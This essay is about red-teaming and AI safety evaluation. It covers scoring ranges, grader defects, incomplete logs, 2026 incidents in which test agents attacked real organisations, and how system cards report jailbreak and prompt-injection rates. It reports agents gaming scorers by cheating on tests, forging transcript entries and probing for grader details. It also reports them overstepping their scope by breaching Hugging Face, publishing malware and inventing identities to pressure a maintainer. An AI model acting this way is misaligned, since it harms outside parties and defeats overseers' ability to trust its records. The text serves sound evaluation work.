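> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged runs that contain the behaviour, recall is the true-positive rate, and F1 combines the two. Dubois and colleagues report an F1 of 0.998 for refusals on 400 samples. GPT-5 had scored only 0.77 at finding flawed airline tasks.

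The high score shows that refusals are comparatively easy to recognise, and a reader looking for subtler behaviour may not do as well. Only one researcher assigned the labels. The paper names GPT-5 as the reader in one sentence and Sonnet 4 in the next. The team also revised a definition after seeing the errors, then tested the new version against the same labels, which is a weaker test than using fresh ones.

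When a test finds no violations, the unflagged attempts are the most important ones to check. Suppose an automated reader examines 480 of the shop's attempts and flags nothing, and an employee then reads 60 of them at random and also finds nothing. The 480 attempts could still contain up to 21 missed violations at the usual 95% confidence level. When a behaviour is rare, Dubois and colleagues suggest starting with a broader reader that flags too much and having people review what it flags. The shop could flag every attempt in which the assistant used the refund system, whatever it told the customer.

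The database excludes incomplete runs, which makes sense for measuring how often models refuse. A red team would need to keep those runs, because they include timeouts and crashes, and some of those may be successful attacks.

### Three time horizons from the same runs

Sometimes people understand what a log contains and still disagree about how to score it. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated. In some tasks, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

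The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, but METR does not describe any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a long time horizon, and the confidence interval reflects that loss.

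The logs can't show which figure is closest to the model's honest ability, because the model never made an honest attempt at those tasks. But they did reveal the problem. With only a list of passes and fails, METR would have counted every exploit that fooled the grader as a success. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) distinguishes evidence that a result occurred from evidence of how the agent achieved it. A benchmark can provide the first kind of evidence without the second.

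A red team faces the same choice when an attempt times out, and whichever option it picks, it is guessing about something the log doesn't contain.

### Reporting a range

METR published all three figures. Gao and Zhou (2026), in *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?*, propose a standard way of showing how far missing records could change a score. For each test case, they write a checklist based on the benchmark's own definition of success and compare it with the files stored from a completed run. The files either support the claimed success, contradict it, or are insufficient to decide. If *N* runs include *P* supported successes and *U* unknown outcomes, the share of successes lies between

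> P / N and (P + U) / N

The lower end treats every unknown outcome as a failure, and the upper end treats every one as a success. Gao and Zhou audited runs from five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Reported score | Range supported by the records | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 61.0% | 15.9% to 65.9% | 50.0% |
| τ³-bench retail (customer service) | 77.0% | 70.7% to 71.0% | 0.3% |
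| AppWorld (everyday apps) | 73.3% | 73.3% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo (tasks and attacks) | 80.7% | 63.7% to 80.3% | 16.7% |
| MiniWoB (small web tasks) | 40.0% | 39.3% | 0.0% |

The AgentDojo row is relevant to many of the planted-content experiments, although its 80.7% is a combined score for tasks and security, not an attack success rate. For one run in six, the stored files were not enough to confirm the result, often because they lacked the application's final state, so checking those results requires repeating the runs.

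The retail benchmark has almost no missing records, but its reported score is about six points above the top of its range. In 24 runs, the grader's verdict did not match the recorded actions. So nearly complete records and a narrow range do not show that a reported score is right.

The range describes a fixed set of runs and gets narrower only with better records, unlike a confidence interval, which allows for the luck of sampling and gets narrower with more runs. According to *AgentEval* (Ruiqi Gao, 2026), the range assumes that every run has a definite outcome, even if nobody knows it, and that the verdicts counted as established are correct. It does not assume that the missing outcomes resemble the known ones.

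*AgentEval* also includes an experiment on missing data. An agent handled customers' returns in 192 runs and met all the requirements in 187 of them. When the experimenter removed the required fields from copies of the records, an ordinary checker marked all 192 copies as failures, while a checker that first looked for missing fields marked them all as unknown. In a red-teaming run, the ordinary checker's mistake could easily produce a perfect score, because a check for a refund won't find one in an empty record.

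In another test, half of the records were withheld. The remaining half contained 92 successes, so the overall success rate could be anywhere from 47.9% to 97.9%. The true rate was 97.4%, almost at the upper end, so the midpoint of such a range is no better an estimate than any other value in it.

### The range for the shop

Suppose that 40 of the shop's 520 attempts were never delivered or timed out, and the other 480 have complete records and no refund in the ledger. If the report doesn't separate the undelivered attempts from the timeouts, readers can't rule out that all 40 reached the assistant and succeeded. "0 successes" then means that between 0 and 40 of the 520 attempts succeeded, or 0% to 7.7%.

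The rule of three also gives an upper limit of 0.62% from the 480 valid attempts, but only for further attempts like those 480. The shop can't apply this limit to the 40 missing attempts, because whatever made them fail may also have made them different from the valid ones.

Better records can narrow the range quickly. If a delivery log shows that 25 of the 40 attempts with unknown outcomes never left the queue, those 25 drop out of the count, leaving 15 unknown outcomes in 495 delivered attempts. The range then shrinks to between 0% and 3.0%. If the shop instead doubled the run to 1,040 attempts and again lost one in 13, the limit for the valid attempts would fall to 0.31%, but the range for all attempts would still reach 7.7%.

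The shop should therefore report the counts themselves: 480 attempts with no refund, 25 undelivered and 15 unknown.

### Defects in the grader

All of these ranges assume that the established verdicts are correct. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, asks whether anyone would notice a broken grader, since the grader is what normally exposes errors. In Chen's own experiments with τ-bench, nobody noticed at first that the grader was broken.

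The grader compares the database at the end of a run with the state that a correct solution would have produced. To work out that state, it resets the database and carries out the reference solution, which it then leaves in place. The first verdict is still correct, and the benchmark's own software uses that one. Chen's software scored each run separately after the session had ended, when the database already held the reference solution, so the grader was comparing the correct answer with itself. Even an agent that ended the conversation without changing anything could pass the database check.

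Chen couldn't rerun the 4,320 affected runs, because the provider doesn't offer fixed versions of its models. But the logs contained every tool call, so Chen could replay them on a clean database. The replay reproduced all 33,402 recorded tool results exactly. The overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, with 1,244 runs changing from success to failure and none changing the other way.

The error also distorted comparisons between agents. Each of the four lost 24 to 34 percentage points, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place to third. Much smaller grading errors can matter when agents' scores are close. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found that the scores of neighbouring agents in the top ten of SWE-bench Verified differ by less than the errors in its tests.

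The equivalent defect in a red-teaming run would hide successful attacks. If the shop's software resets the refund ledger for the next attempt before the state check reads it, the check will find no refunds in any run, and the records will look complete.

Chen developed eight checks to find such defects. Some test whether scoring a run changes the data, or whether scoring it twice gives different verdicts. Others test whether the grader fails an agent that does nothing and passes the reference solution. Chen then deliberately broke graders in seven general ways, and the checks detected 54 of the 57 faults that demonstrably changed a grader's behaviour. Because Chen designed the faults, this result is not an estimate of how many unknown defects the checks would find.

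All three misses involved the same fault in different settings, a grader that suppressed its own error messages. The check for that fault needed an error to examine, so when it found none, it recorded "not applicable". It would have been wrong to read that entry as a pass, so every test that a tool marks as not applicable is worth investigating.

The shop can use the same idea to test its state check before trusting a run that finds no problems. Someone issues an undeserved refund by hand to confirm that the check reports it each time it runs. They also open a session in which nothing happens, which should produce no report.

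Other graders work as designed but measure the wrong thing. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) re-examined a benchmark in which agents collect trade records. An invented set of records scored 0.987, the same as the correct set, and an empty file with tidy documentation scored 0.648. The grader compared the number of rows with the number the agent had stated, but never compared the contents with the correct records. A judge that clears the shop's assistant because the assistant says it refused a refund relies on the same kind of self-report.

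### What the logs don't contain

Re-reading can correct a verdict only if the necessary evidence is in the log. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) tested this by removing the screenshots from records of computer-use agents. Without them, one automated judge changed 12 verdicts and the other 13, and each found only about half as many cases in which the original grader had wrongly failed an agent. The study recommends releasing actions, observations, screenshots, tool inputs and outputs, timestamps and state changes along with the scores.

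Even that list covers only what someone set up the software to record. If the assistant sends gift vouchers through a system that keeps no log, re-reading the chat transcripts won't reveal them. Logs can also miss delayed effects. If a false note in a customer's file leads to a refund two days later, a log that closes at the end of each attempt will contain the note but not the refund.

Detailed records can also lack the information needed to answer a particular question. Gao and Zhou's audit found no unknown outcomes for AppWorld, but Chen couldn't test AppWorld's grader because the recorded calls were not enough to reconstruct the correct final state.

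An intact log may also come from a different system than the one being assessed. *AgentEval* altered 48 copies of stored evidence, and a check that only looked for changed files accepted 36 of them. The files in those 36 were unchanged, but the specification, the random seed or some other part of the setup no longer matched the assessment. The shop's result could go out of date in the same way if someone changed the system prompt after the run and left the old report in place.

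Re-reading logs and auditing records can't show how a system would have behaved in tests that nobody ran. For example, two assistants could produce identical logs for all 520 chat prompts, even though one of them makes a payment whenever a forwarded e-mail claims that the manager has approved it.

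## Test incidents of 2026 and the records that revealed them

Logs can also contain serious problems that nobody has looked for. In July and August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and UK AISI each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real organisations or people during tests of their hacking skills. All three had stored records of the attacks, but none learned about the attacks from the test's score. Their accounts are Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

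### Scores that only count flags

The tests measured how well a model can break into computer systems. In a common format called capture the flag, evaluators hide a secret string (the flag) on another machine, and the agent must break in and retrieve it. To measure the model's full ability, evaluators switch off some of the public version's safeguards.

Like the benchmark scores that don't reflect harmful actions, a score based on flags is the same whether an agent stayed inside the exercise or attacked a stranger's server. The shop's test has the same weakness, since its result would still be 0 undeserved refunds if the assistant sent a real customer's address to someone during the run.

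None of the three organisations published scores for the affected runs, so readers can't tell whether the attacks counted as passes or fails. OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each of which asks the agent to exploit a specified weakness in a program. According to the instructions, any other method would fail. But Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who spent six days at OpenAI investigating for METR, write in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI's version did not check the method, so a correct flag would have passed however the agent got it.

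Models may have passed some tasks this way. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks (269 to 359) are impossible by the specified method. OpenAI counts only 198 tasks that no model has ever solved. Unless the estimate is too high, models have produced correct answers to at least 71 tasks that can't be solved as intended. This is an inference from two totals, and a list of passes can't confirm it.

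The agents' written reasoning shows that they expected a check. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. If so, the agents attacked a real company to get around a check that did not exist. OpenAI's report puts more weight on another motive, which was to find the solutions online. Even with full transcripts, investigators can disagree about why an agent did something.

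### How each organisation found out

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to begin a review on 23 July of 141,006 stored runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. By the next day, Anthropic had found six runs in which a model gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. The earliest run dated from April, so evidence had been in the transcripts for about three months.

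In four of the runs, the agent got into a company's database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the package registry's security software removed it. In the last, it scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

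A metadata field for internet access would probably have been wrong. According to the prompt, the model had no access, and neither Anthropic nor its evaluation partner, Irregular, knew that the machines were connected. A field copied from the test plan records only what the evaluators intended. To find out whether a machine is offline, evaluators have to try to connect from it or check the network log.

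UK AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access while measuring the models' maximum ability and comparing a new simulated network with an existing one. On 28 July, its security team's general monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI acknowledges that it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation in real time. An agent using only ordinary web traffic might have gone unnoticed for longer.

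In the most serious case, the agent invented several identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused. In a blog post about UK AISI's technical report, the programmer Willison (2026) writes that someone publicly warned about the code and the agent responded with a denial. An outsider had therefore recognised the attack while the agent was still running, presumably without knowing that it came from a government test.

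Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports, but could not identify the model behind them. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking about its own data.

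On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym run. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. The matching credentials connected Hugging Face's logs of an attack by an unknown agent to OpenAI's logs of agents whose victim the responders had not yet identified.

| Test | What it was meant to measure | Score of the affected runs | How the event came to light | Gap in the records or their use |
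|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from April | Ability to break into simulated systems | Not published | Review of stored transcripts, 23–24 July | Nobody had read the transcripts or network logs thoroughly |
| OpenAI, July | Ability to exploit a specified weakness | Not published | Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI's security alert, then matching credentials on 20 July | Monitoring of the models' reasoning concentrated on coding work, not research runs |
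| UK AISI, 25–28 July | Maximum hacking ability, and a comparison of two simulated networks | Not published | General security alert, 28 July | No monitoring built for the evaluation |

### Warnings that people had seen

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble before July. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through a shared software service and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the same service for messages, but the on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop the run.

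Late on 4 July, the agents' activity made the service unavailable. Responders investigated the next day and found that someone had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline, repaired it, and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July.

In these cases, people read the records but treated the events as a problem with one piece of software. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or see how important the communication between agents was. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. That seems fair for 5 July, when the responders knew about the administrator access. The 27 June alert is harder to judge because OpenAI does not report how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless.

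OpenAI now also monitors its models' written reasoning during research runs, and claims that this would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its detection of such behaviour after studying the incident, so catching this incident is an easy test. The report also gives no false-alarm rate. If the monitor raises too many alarms, somebody could decide that a run can continue despite one, as happened with the alert of 27 June.

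### Gaps and forgeries in the transcripts

The Hugging Face investigation also tested how reliable the logs were. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

To check whether the transcripts were complete, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the transcripts recorded only a little over 90% of it because most transcripts had small gaps. The shop could do the same by picking refunds at random from its ledger and looking for each one in the attempt log. This check can't find events that are missing from both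 records.

In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, agents trying to fool the automated scorer forged entries, so that the recorded command or its output did not match what the agent had really run. The forgeries Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious trials, but their automated search missed at least one other, and they can't rule out subtler ones.

OpenAI, however, writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the 7%. OpenAI may mean different logs from the transcripts it gave the investigators, but neither report explains the difference. It is safer for other evaluators to assume that an agent able to take over its test machine may be able to alter records made there. They need at least one record from outside the machine, such as a network log or a state check that the agent can't reach.

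The investigators could not read all the transcripts, so they relied heavily on agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. The same model ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, and an unreleased research model ran nearly all the rest. The reading agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch any of the reading agents lying, but aren't confident they would have.

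OpenAI also set the period under investigation, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The account of the warnings in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI alone. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has said an investigation covering such questions could take weeks or months.

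### Out-of-scope actions as an outcome

UK AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs with seven models. Two of the actions came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 from Anthropic's Mythos 5, so the remaining nine runs were all of Mythos 5. As a rough rate, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in 1 of 35 (3%).

These percentages are a weak basis for comparison. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts and instructions it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without exceeding its scope. Red Sky Alliance's *Mythos 5* reports that UK AISI itself calls the 19 a count, not a rate.

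The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that UK AISI also had not told the agents explicitly what they must not do on the internet. Inventing a person to deceive a maintainer is clearly wrong, but milder actions are harder to classify without a written rule. If evaluators write the rules only after reading the logs, they may fit them to what they happened to find.

Evaluators can reliably measure the rate of out-of-scope actions only if they decide in advance to count them. They then need a written boundary, targets outside it that an agent can safely attack, and a way to check whether the state of those targets has changed. The shop could fill its test system with invented customers and check whether the assistant discloses or changes anything in their accounts while it handles the outsider's e-mails.

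The rate at which an agent attacks systems in a simulation may not carry over to real ones. In Anthropic's incidents, the models often treated real systems as part of the exercise. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its malicious package would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that the internet it had reached was simulated. An internal research model stopped its attack once it concluded in its reasoning that the target was real. A simulation could therefore overstate how often an agent would knowingly attack a real company, though it may better predict the behavior of an agent that can't tell real systems from simulated ones.

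After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI created a measure of how readily a model compromises systems outside the task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software of a public product. This is another reason to treat the system prompt and software as part of the target. But OpenAI does not publish the starting rate, and a drop from 30% to 0.3% would leave a much greater risk than one from 0.3% to 0.003%.

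### From a few cases to a rate

Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, and UK AISI's 10 in 122 is about 1 in 12. The two rates differ by a factor of nearly 2,000, and neither measures how often AI agents attack outsiders in general. UK AISI's agents all had internet access. Anthropic's total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and Anthropic does not say in how many of those runs the machine was really connected, or estimate how many incidents its review may have missed.

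The known cases are also a biased sample, because they include only incidents that somebody discovered. Hugging Face caught an intrusion into its own systems, and UK AISI's agent happened to use a channel that the security team was watching. Less noticeable incidents are less likely to be found unless someone re-reads the transcripts, as Anthropic did. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour. A lack of disclosures does not show that an organisation had no incidents, because it may never have looked for them.

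The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that the first two disclosures did not establish an industry pattern, although the risk was no longer hypothetical. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) says that two testing organisations, one of them UK AISI, reported further cases days later. These cases make it less likely that the first two were flukes, but there is still no total number of tests from which to calculate how often such incidents occur.

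The cases are equally weak evidence for comparing models. Of Anthropic's three models, only the newest stopped when it recognised a real target. Anthropic considers this consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warns that these were three separate incidents, not a controlled experiment. The incidents differed in scenario as well as in model.

But a single confirmed case refutes the claim that an organisation would certainly notice if its test agents attacked somebody. Anthropic could have made that claim in good faith in June. The shop can test whether it would notice by having someone make the test assistant email an outside address that the shop secretly owns. That person tells nobody on the evaluation team and waits to see whether anyone reports the email.

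## What published safety reports disclose

Most people outside a company never see its logs. They get a system card, or model report, in which the developer describes a new model and its safety tests. Kaur reviewed nine of these from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, published between 2023 and May 2025. Across them, she found only one binary harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. None of the documents included the information on correlated results that a reader needs to interpret such a rate. She calls the review preliminary and leaves the full audit to a separate paper.

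### Four prompts out of 328

The only exact rate evidently comes from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sent the model 328 held-out prompts and compared its responses with a standard refusal. The model's response scored as more harmful than the refusal for four prompts, or 1.2% (95% confidence interval 0.33% to 3.09%).

But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones, so readers can't work out the chance that a single response is harmful. In one of the four cases, the attack disrupted the model in about half of the responses. So if a prompt counted as soon as one of its five responses was harmful, the four prompts produced between 5 and 18 harmful responses, or 0.3% to 1.1% of the total. If the count used an average over the five, some of the other 324 prompts could also have produced harmful responses,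 and the range would be wider.

Kaur considers the rate per response more relevant to deployment because responses are what users receive. For an attacker who tries the same prompt five times, though, the rate per prompt may be more relevant. Anthropic could have covered both cases by reporting one more figure.

### System cards from the second half of 2026

Newer cards contain more detail. When VentureBeat compared the reports for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, OpenAI's did not show how success rates changed with repeated attempts, and Google's gave improvements over earlier models but no absolute rates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), first published on 3 September, does include repeated attempts. Four of its tests differ in ways that a reader has to know before using the results:

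| Test | Attacker | What the rate counts | Safeguards outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed jailbreaks | Prompts by models that had to jailbreak earlier GPT models | Single prompts | Off |
| Multi-turn jailbreaks | Adapts to the model's answers | Whether the model resists all *n* attempts | Off |
| Planted instructions | 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's public contests | At least one success in 1, 10 or 15 attempts | On |
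| Honeypot | None; a hard hacking task offers a forbidden shortcut | Runs in which the model attacks the shortcut | Off |

The jailbreak results therefore describe the model alone, and a customer who uses it through ChatGPT gets additional protection. For the multi-turn test, OpenAI also says that the criterion is whether a response could meaningfully help with the harmful request. A reader would also need the judge's error rates to correct the reported rates.

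The fixed jailbreaks are weaker evidence of improvement than they seem. OpenAI chose prompts designed to beat its earlier models, and it warns that those models do badly for this reason. A new model would do better on these prompts even if it were just as vulnerable to attacks designed against it, as CAISI found when new attacks raised a success rate from 11% to 81%. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training. This guards against a model that has only learned to resist the training attacks, but it doesn't remove the advantage of being newer than the prompts. The adaptive multi-turn test is better evidence of improvement, and OpenAI didn't use its attackers in training either.

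OpenAI's internal test of planted instructions calls for similar caution. The share of resisted attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, but the test uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and OpenAI also trained Astra with the GPT-Red approach. On Gray Swan's attacks, the estimated success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra. Because those attacks came from outside OpenAI, I expect that improvement to be the better guide to attacks the company has not seen.

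### One model with two scores

*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a comparison from July, when Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. The comparison puts the chance that at least one of 15 prompt injection attempts succeeds at 2.0% for Opus 5 and 20.0% for Sol. OpenAI reports a figure of 27.0% for Sol on Gray Swan's benchmark.

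The two companies used different sets of attacks. OpenAI's has 1,810 attacks, and TechFeed, a news aggregator, reports that Anthropic's has 1,130. OpenAI also warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models. Either could explain the gap between 2.0% in one card and 8.5% in the other. Opus 5 may well resist planted instructions better than Astra, but a buyer can't work out by how much from these two figures.

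A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If every scenario had that same chance, 15 attempts would succeed in about 3.0% of scenarios. The published figure is 2.0%, so a few scenarios are probably much weaker than the rest. TechFeed reports that there were 28 scenarios. Both published rates would result if one scenario had a 5.3% chance per attempt and the other 27 had none, or if two had a 2.2% chance each and the other 26 had none. With several hundred attempts, an attacker would almost certainly break the one weak scenario in the first case (3.6% of the 28) and both weak scenarios in the second (7.1%). The shop's outsider has weeks to keep trying, so its owners would need the success rate for each scenario and a description of the weak ones.

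### Published zeros

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's browser agent succeeded in 0% of 129 test scenarios. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is 2.3% for similar scenarios with the same attacker and safeguards. The safeguards can make a large difference, since VentureBeat reported that attacks on an earlier Claude model succeeded in 31.5% of attempts across 129 browser environments before the safeguards engaged.

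After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a honeypot test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks by planting a second flag in the software around them, where no well-behaved model should look. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted flag in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none.

A reader can still estimate a rough limit without the number of runs. Astra solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs, and no whole number of successes gives 1.3% with fewer than 75 runs. If both figures cover the same runs and the runs were independent, the upper limit on the rate of attacks on the planted flag is at most about 4%. OpenAI rightly notes that the test involves only two planted services and does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

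Some zeros in the card are probably due to chance. In simulated office work, Astra disrupted a service in 0.0% of cases without instructions on when to ask the user for confirmation, and in 0.3% of cases with them. Telling a model to ask first is unlikely to make it more disruptive. One disruption in 300 to 400 cases would produce the 0.3%, and a run of that size can easily miss such a rare event.

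In the same tests, unauthorised transactions occurred in 4.3% of cases with the confirmation instructions. OpenAI made these tasks difficult with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, not with an outsider who wants money. The shop's refund tool and system prompt would also make its assistant a different target, so the 4.3% figure does not measure the shop's risk of giving an undeserved refund.

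OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short version of the full card, omits most of these limits. It describes Astra as "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks and planted instructions but gives no rates. The only test size it reports is for a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks. On 9 September, OpenAI added a warning to the full card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, but the overview does not include this warning.

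A card can also go out of date. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because of a faulty configuration, and noted the change in a log at the top of the card. Without such a log, two readers could accurately quote different scores from the same document. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that, for biological tests, Anthropic ran its final rounds of safety evaluations on the model version it released.

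### The same tests for every developer

Independent testers can avoid some of these problems by running one procedure on many models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers using planted instructions succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against an open Nvidia model. Small details of the test are unlikely to explain a difference that large.

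The 2.3% figure still applies to a particular attacker. Google DeepMind's attacker, with up to 320 tries and harmless goals, broke Argon in 34 of 100 scenarios. The tracker's main figures for chemical and biological misuse are the chance of a break in one attempt, and iAfrica reports that the safeguards against such misuse weaken under sustained pressure. Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings. But it also tests models for developers' system cards and is releasing 12 benchmarks developed with Nvidia, so it is not fully independent.

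FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports attacker effort in dollars. Testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each but did not break Claude Fable 5 or Sol. A dollar figure is easier than a percentage to compare with a threat model, because a company can ask whether its attacker has $300. For the two models that testers did not break, the useful number is how much they spent before stopping.

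### Checklists for better reports

Kaur proposes a 22-field template to be completed for each category of harm. Its fields include the unit of counting, the exact number of trials and violations, the responses per prompt, the correlation between results, and the detection rate on a positive control. The last field records whether the harm might be too rare for any feasible test to rule out. If Anthropic had used such a template for its result of 4 in 328, it would have stated whether the 4 and the 328 were prompts or responses.

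Kaur expects the template to require mostly reporting and little new measurement. That seems optimistic, because a clean run provides no estimate of the correlation, and few developers can know how often their procedure would report a violation in an acceptable system. The template also has no field for the judge, the active safeguards or the version of the target, all of which can change a rate.

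*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Under these criteria, a developer should name the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the model that graded the answers, and say whether anyone compared that model's grades with those of people or other graders. The developer should also state what result would have changed the conclusion. The criteria apply to the reporting and not the test itself, so a bad evaluation could still meet all of them if it is described honestly.

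In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they chose because the reports were detailed. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met, partly or fully, by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. No report gave an example question, a full account of how the testers got the best performance out of the model, or concrete conditions under which the developer would have reached a different conclusion.

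A missing detail in a safety report can hide a change in risk. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of virology troubleshooting in which the models picked one correct answer from a list. The test's creators later recommended a harder version, in which a model has to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have hidden the improvement. OpenAI named the format, but readers had no way to know how much it mattered.

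Reed and colleagues also helped to write STREAM, so they were grading developers by their own standard, and had to make some subjective judgments. To reduce this problem, they had two people assess most of the evaluations separately and sent the results to the companies for comment. The three reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and concern benchmarks of dangerous knowledge. STREAM's first version excludes red teaming, though many of its criteria would transfer easily.

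Kirgis and colleagues report that open-source evaluation tools now support standard log formats, and that leaderboards such as SWE-bench have started to release logs with their scores. A common format lets outsiders use the same software on runs from different developers, but to find out whether an agent cheated, they still need its full instructions and constraints as well as its actions. Kirgis and colleagues also want the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision.

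None of these proposals forces a developer to disclose anything:

| Proposal | Gap it closes | Gap it leaves | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaur's template | Exact counts, correlated results, strength of a zero | Judge, safeguards, target version | Nobody |
| STREAM | Test design, grading, model version, interpretation | Red teaming, which is outside its scope | Nobody; developers may adopt it |
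| Standard log formats | Re-analysis across different tools | Whether outsiders get the logs | Users of a tool or leaderboard that requires one |
| OWASP's vendor criteria | Replayable logs and realistic threat models | What developers tell the public | Vendors whose customers put the criteria in a contract |
| NIST's attack taxonomy | Common terms for attackers' goals and access | Counts and judge errors | Nobody; it is voluntary guidance |

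The shop could get more disclosure through a contract than from any of the public standards. Before it pays for a red-teaming service, it can require the service to report the counts in Kaur's checklist, the details about the judge and safeguards in STREAM's, and any undelivered attacks and unknown outcomes, which neither checklist includes.

### Reasons for withholding logs

Some omissions are hard to defend. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's much longer one for Opus 4.5 both mention tests from which the company learned a lot, without giving the results. Developers could publish many more violation counts, since these rarely help an attacker.

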